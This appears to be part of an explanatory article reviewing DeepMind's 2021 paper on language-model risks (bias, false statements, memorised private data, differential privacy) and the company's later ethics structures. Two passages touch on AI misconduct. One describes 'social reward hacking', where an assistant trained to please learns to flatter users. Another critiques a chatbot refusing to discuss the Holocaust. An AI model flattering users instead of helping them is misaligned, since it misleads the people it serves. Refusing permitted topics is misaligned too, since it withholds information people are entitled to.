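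Many of these risks arise because developers train a language model to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text, and a model that does this well also reproduces the text's prejudices. In one test the paper cites, GPT-3 completed an analogy by matching "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases.

The paper concludes that language models are never "value neutral". Legassick and Harding had written the same about technology in general in 2017, but the paper gives a more specific reason. The values come from the training text, so a model can pick them up even if no engineer intended them or knew about them. Developers still choose the text, so they have some responsibility for what the model learns from it.

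False statements have a related cause. A model estimates how likely a sentence is, and a likely sentence need not be true. If a model learns from "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", it may assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which may be false and isn't in the training text. Removing errors from the training text would therefore not be enough to prevent false statements. The paper also suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it and stop checking.

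### From training data to a privacy leak

The paper traces the leaking of private information, for example, from cause to remedy. The risk starts with training text scraped from the web, which contains names, addresses and telephone numbers. Some of these are there because someone else posted them or a company lost control of its data.

A model can memorise such passages and repeat them later. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples they drew from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, were word-for-word copies of training text, some of which contained personal details. The model produced these copies without any attempt to trick it, and larger models memorised more.

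The harm resembles that of doxing, where someone publishes a person's private details online, often to frighten or punish them. The paper's real-world example is Lee Luda, a chatbot made by the South Korean company ScatterLab. The chatbot gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Users brought a class action, and the company was fined for collecting data without consent.

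A developer could try to remove private details before training, or restrict who may use the finished model and for what. Another remedy is differential privacy, a method of training that limits how much any single record can affect the result. In its standard form, a training procedure *M* is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models. When ε and δ are small, the procedure would produce nearly the same range of models with or without that record, so the model can reveal little about it. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence during training and adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

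The authors warned that both removing private details and using differential privacy may be impractical for text scraped from the web. For example, differential privacy protects individual records, but a person's address may appear on fifty pages and so in fifty records. These difficulties are hard to reconcile with the authors' belief that there is a feasible way to mitigate every risk in the paper. Restricting access to the model may be more practical, but it leaves the private details inside.

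None of this would stop a model from correctly guessing something private, such as a user's religion, based on how the user writes. Such a guess relies on patterns in other people's data, so deleting the user's own records would not help. The authors therefore treated these guesses as a separate risk and suggested preventing models from making certain kinds of inference.

### Remedies that cause other harm

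The paper is most useful on conflicts between remedies, which a team that measured only toxicity would miss. Developers can filter out toxic language, but the filters more often wrongly flag text in African American English, so a model trained with one may be politer but work less well for Black users. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Holocaust to avoid producing hate speech withholds history that people ought to be able to learn.

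The authors were also clearer than the launch post about who should act. They placed much of the responsibility on the organisations that build language models, which included DeepMind, because few outsiders had access to the models, and products followed research too quickly for others to study the risks first. They said a model is not safe to deploy if its harmful language remains insufficiently controlled, but not what DeepMind should do if it could not make a model safe enough in time.

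### The missing probabilities

The method's main limit is that it does not estimate how likely or how serious each harm is. A risk counts as "observed" whether it has happened once or a million times. The figure for GPT-2 does not fill this gap either. At a rate of 0.1%, a million samples would contain about 1,000 copied passages, but most copied text is harmless, and the rate does not measure how many people would be hurt. A company that could afford to fix only five of the 21 risks could not use the list to choose them.

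The paper also applies its labels inconsistently. It marks gender stereotyping by assistants as "observed" based on voice assistants, although it notes that most such products did not yet use language models. It marks disinformation as "anticipated", even though automated submissions had already swamped an American consultation on internet regulation in 2017. Simpler bots produced those submissions, so "anticipated" is defensible for language models, but by the same standard stereotyping by assistants should also have been marked "anticipated".

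The paper leaves out the benefits of language models, most harm from training them, and dangers that depended on abilities several years away. It acknowledges these omissions and calls its list a starting point. Because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, it can't settle whether anyone should build a particular model.

### How the warnings held up

Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a profile on a Chinese technology news site, credits Gabriel's team with warning in 2021 about bias, misinformation, environmental costs, damage to copyright and misplaced trust in human-like systems. It concludes that all these concerns have since proved justified.

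Huxiu's verdict is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement, and it overstates how much the paper predicted. Weidinger and colleagues had already listed bias, misinformation and environmental harm as observed. Copyright and misplaced trust are better tests of their foresight, because they had only anticipated those problems. They expected models to produce work different enough from the original to be legal but similar enough to replace it. They also expected people to credit a fluent chatbot with empathy or good judgement and to rely on it for things like psychotherapy. If Huxiu is right, both predictions came true within five years.

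Gabriel's later work develops the second of them. The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* describes a failure that Gabriel calls "social reward hacking", in which an assistant trained to please its user learns to flatter instead of help. The 2021 paper raised a related concern by comparing chatbots with video recommendation systems, which can encourage excessive use, but it did not single out flattery. According to Huxiu, the later research has influenced how Google trains its Gemini models.

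Gabriel earlier opposed making AI systems too human-like, but now accepts that users are entitled to choose some risks for themselves and that developers shouldn't take away that choice in the name of complete safety. This is a reasonable correction, because a list of harms can make every item on it look like something to eliminate. The argument is less persuasive when the user is lonely or ill, or does not understand the risk.

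Parts of the paper are now out of date. It said that code from language models needed human help to run smoothly, but much of the code that models write no longer does. It also focused on systems that produce text, whereas AI agents now carry out tasks in many steps. Gabriel and colleagues later wrote a 267-page report on agents, according to The Next Web. The report treats alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as it should, as a relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society, so an agent that follows its user's instructions perfectly could still fail by harming someone else.

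### How DeepMind reorganised its ethics work

DeepMind kept "Ethics & Society" as a team name for some time. Goldsmiths' *DeepMind experts visit our AI, Disruptive Technologies and the Law*, an undated report of an online class, describes Gabriel and Isaac as senior research scientists in the "AI Ethics and Society Team". Both were Legassick's co-authors in 2021, so Legassick at least worked with people from that team and may have belonged to it.

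An undated DeepMind job advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, describes a team that worked with projects across the company on their benefits and risks. The bioethicist would help the life sciences teams write ethical guidelines. In 2017 Quartz saw no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work, but by the time of the advertisement, examining that work was the team's main job. If Legassick was still there, his work probably had less to do with public events and outside grants than it had at the start.

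It is unclear when the original unit ended. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), lists it as "put to rest" but gives no closing date. The entry also dates the unit's founding to 2018, a year late. Because it was last edited in July 2026, it cannot show that the unit had closed by 2022.

In slides from September 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) described a different structure. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advised the teams concerned. A second body, the AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, dealt with extreme risks from future systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI). This made ethical review part of the company's ordinary procedures, whereas the 2017 unit had been mainly a research group with its own partners and advisers.

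No one person is known to lead all of DeepMind's ethics work in 2026. Gabriel leads research on how AGI could affect the economy, politics and social relationships, according to Huxiu. The company's DeepMind Institute publishes essays on similar questions, including one that assesses eleven economic policies for dealing with disruption from AI. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, the former Fellow, wrote its introduction. No source found connects Legassick with the institute or either council.

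### Legassick's present role

Legassick's current role is unknown. The last recorded job title is co-lead of DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017, and the last dated affiliation is with DeepMind, in December 2021. No current staff page, professional profile or more recent paper naming Legassick has been found, though one may exist. This is only weak evidence that Legassick has left DeepMind, because many people at a company of that size have no public staff page and never publish a paper.
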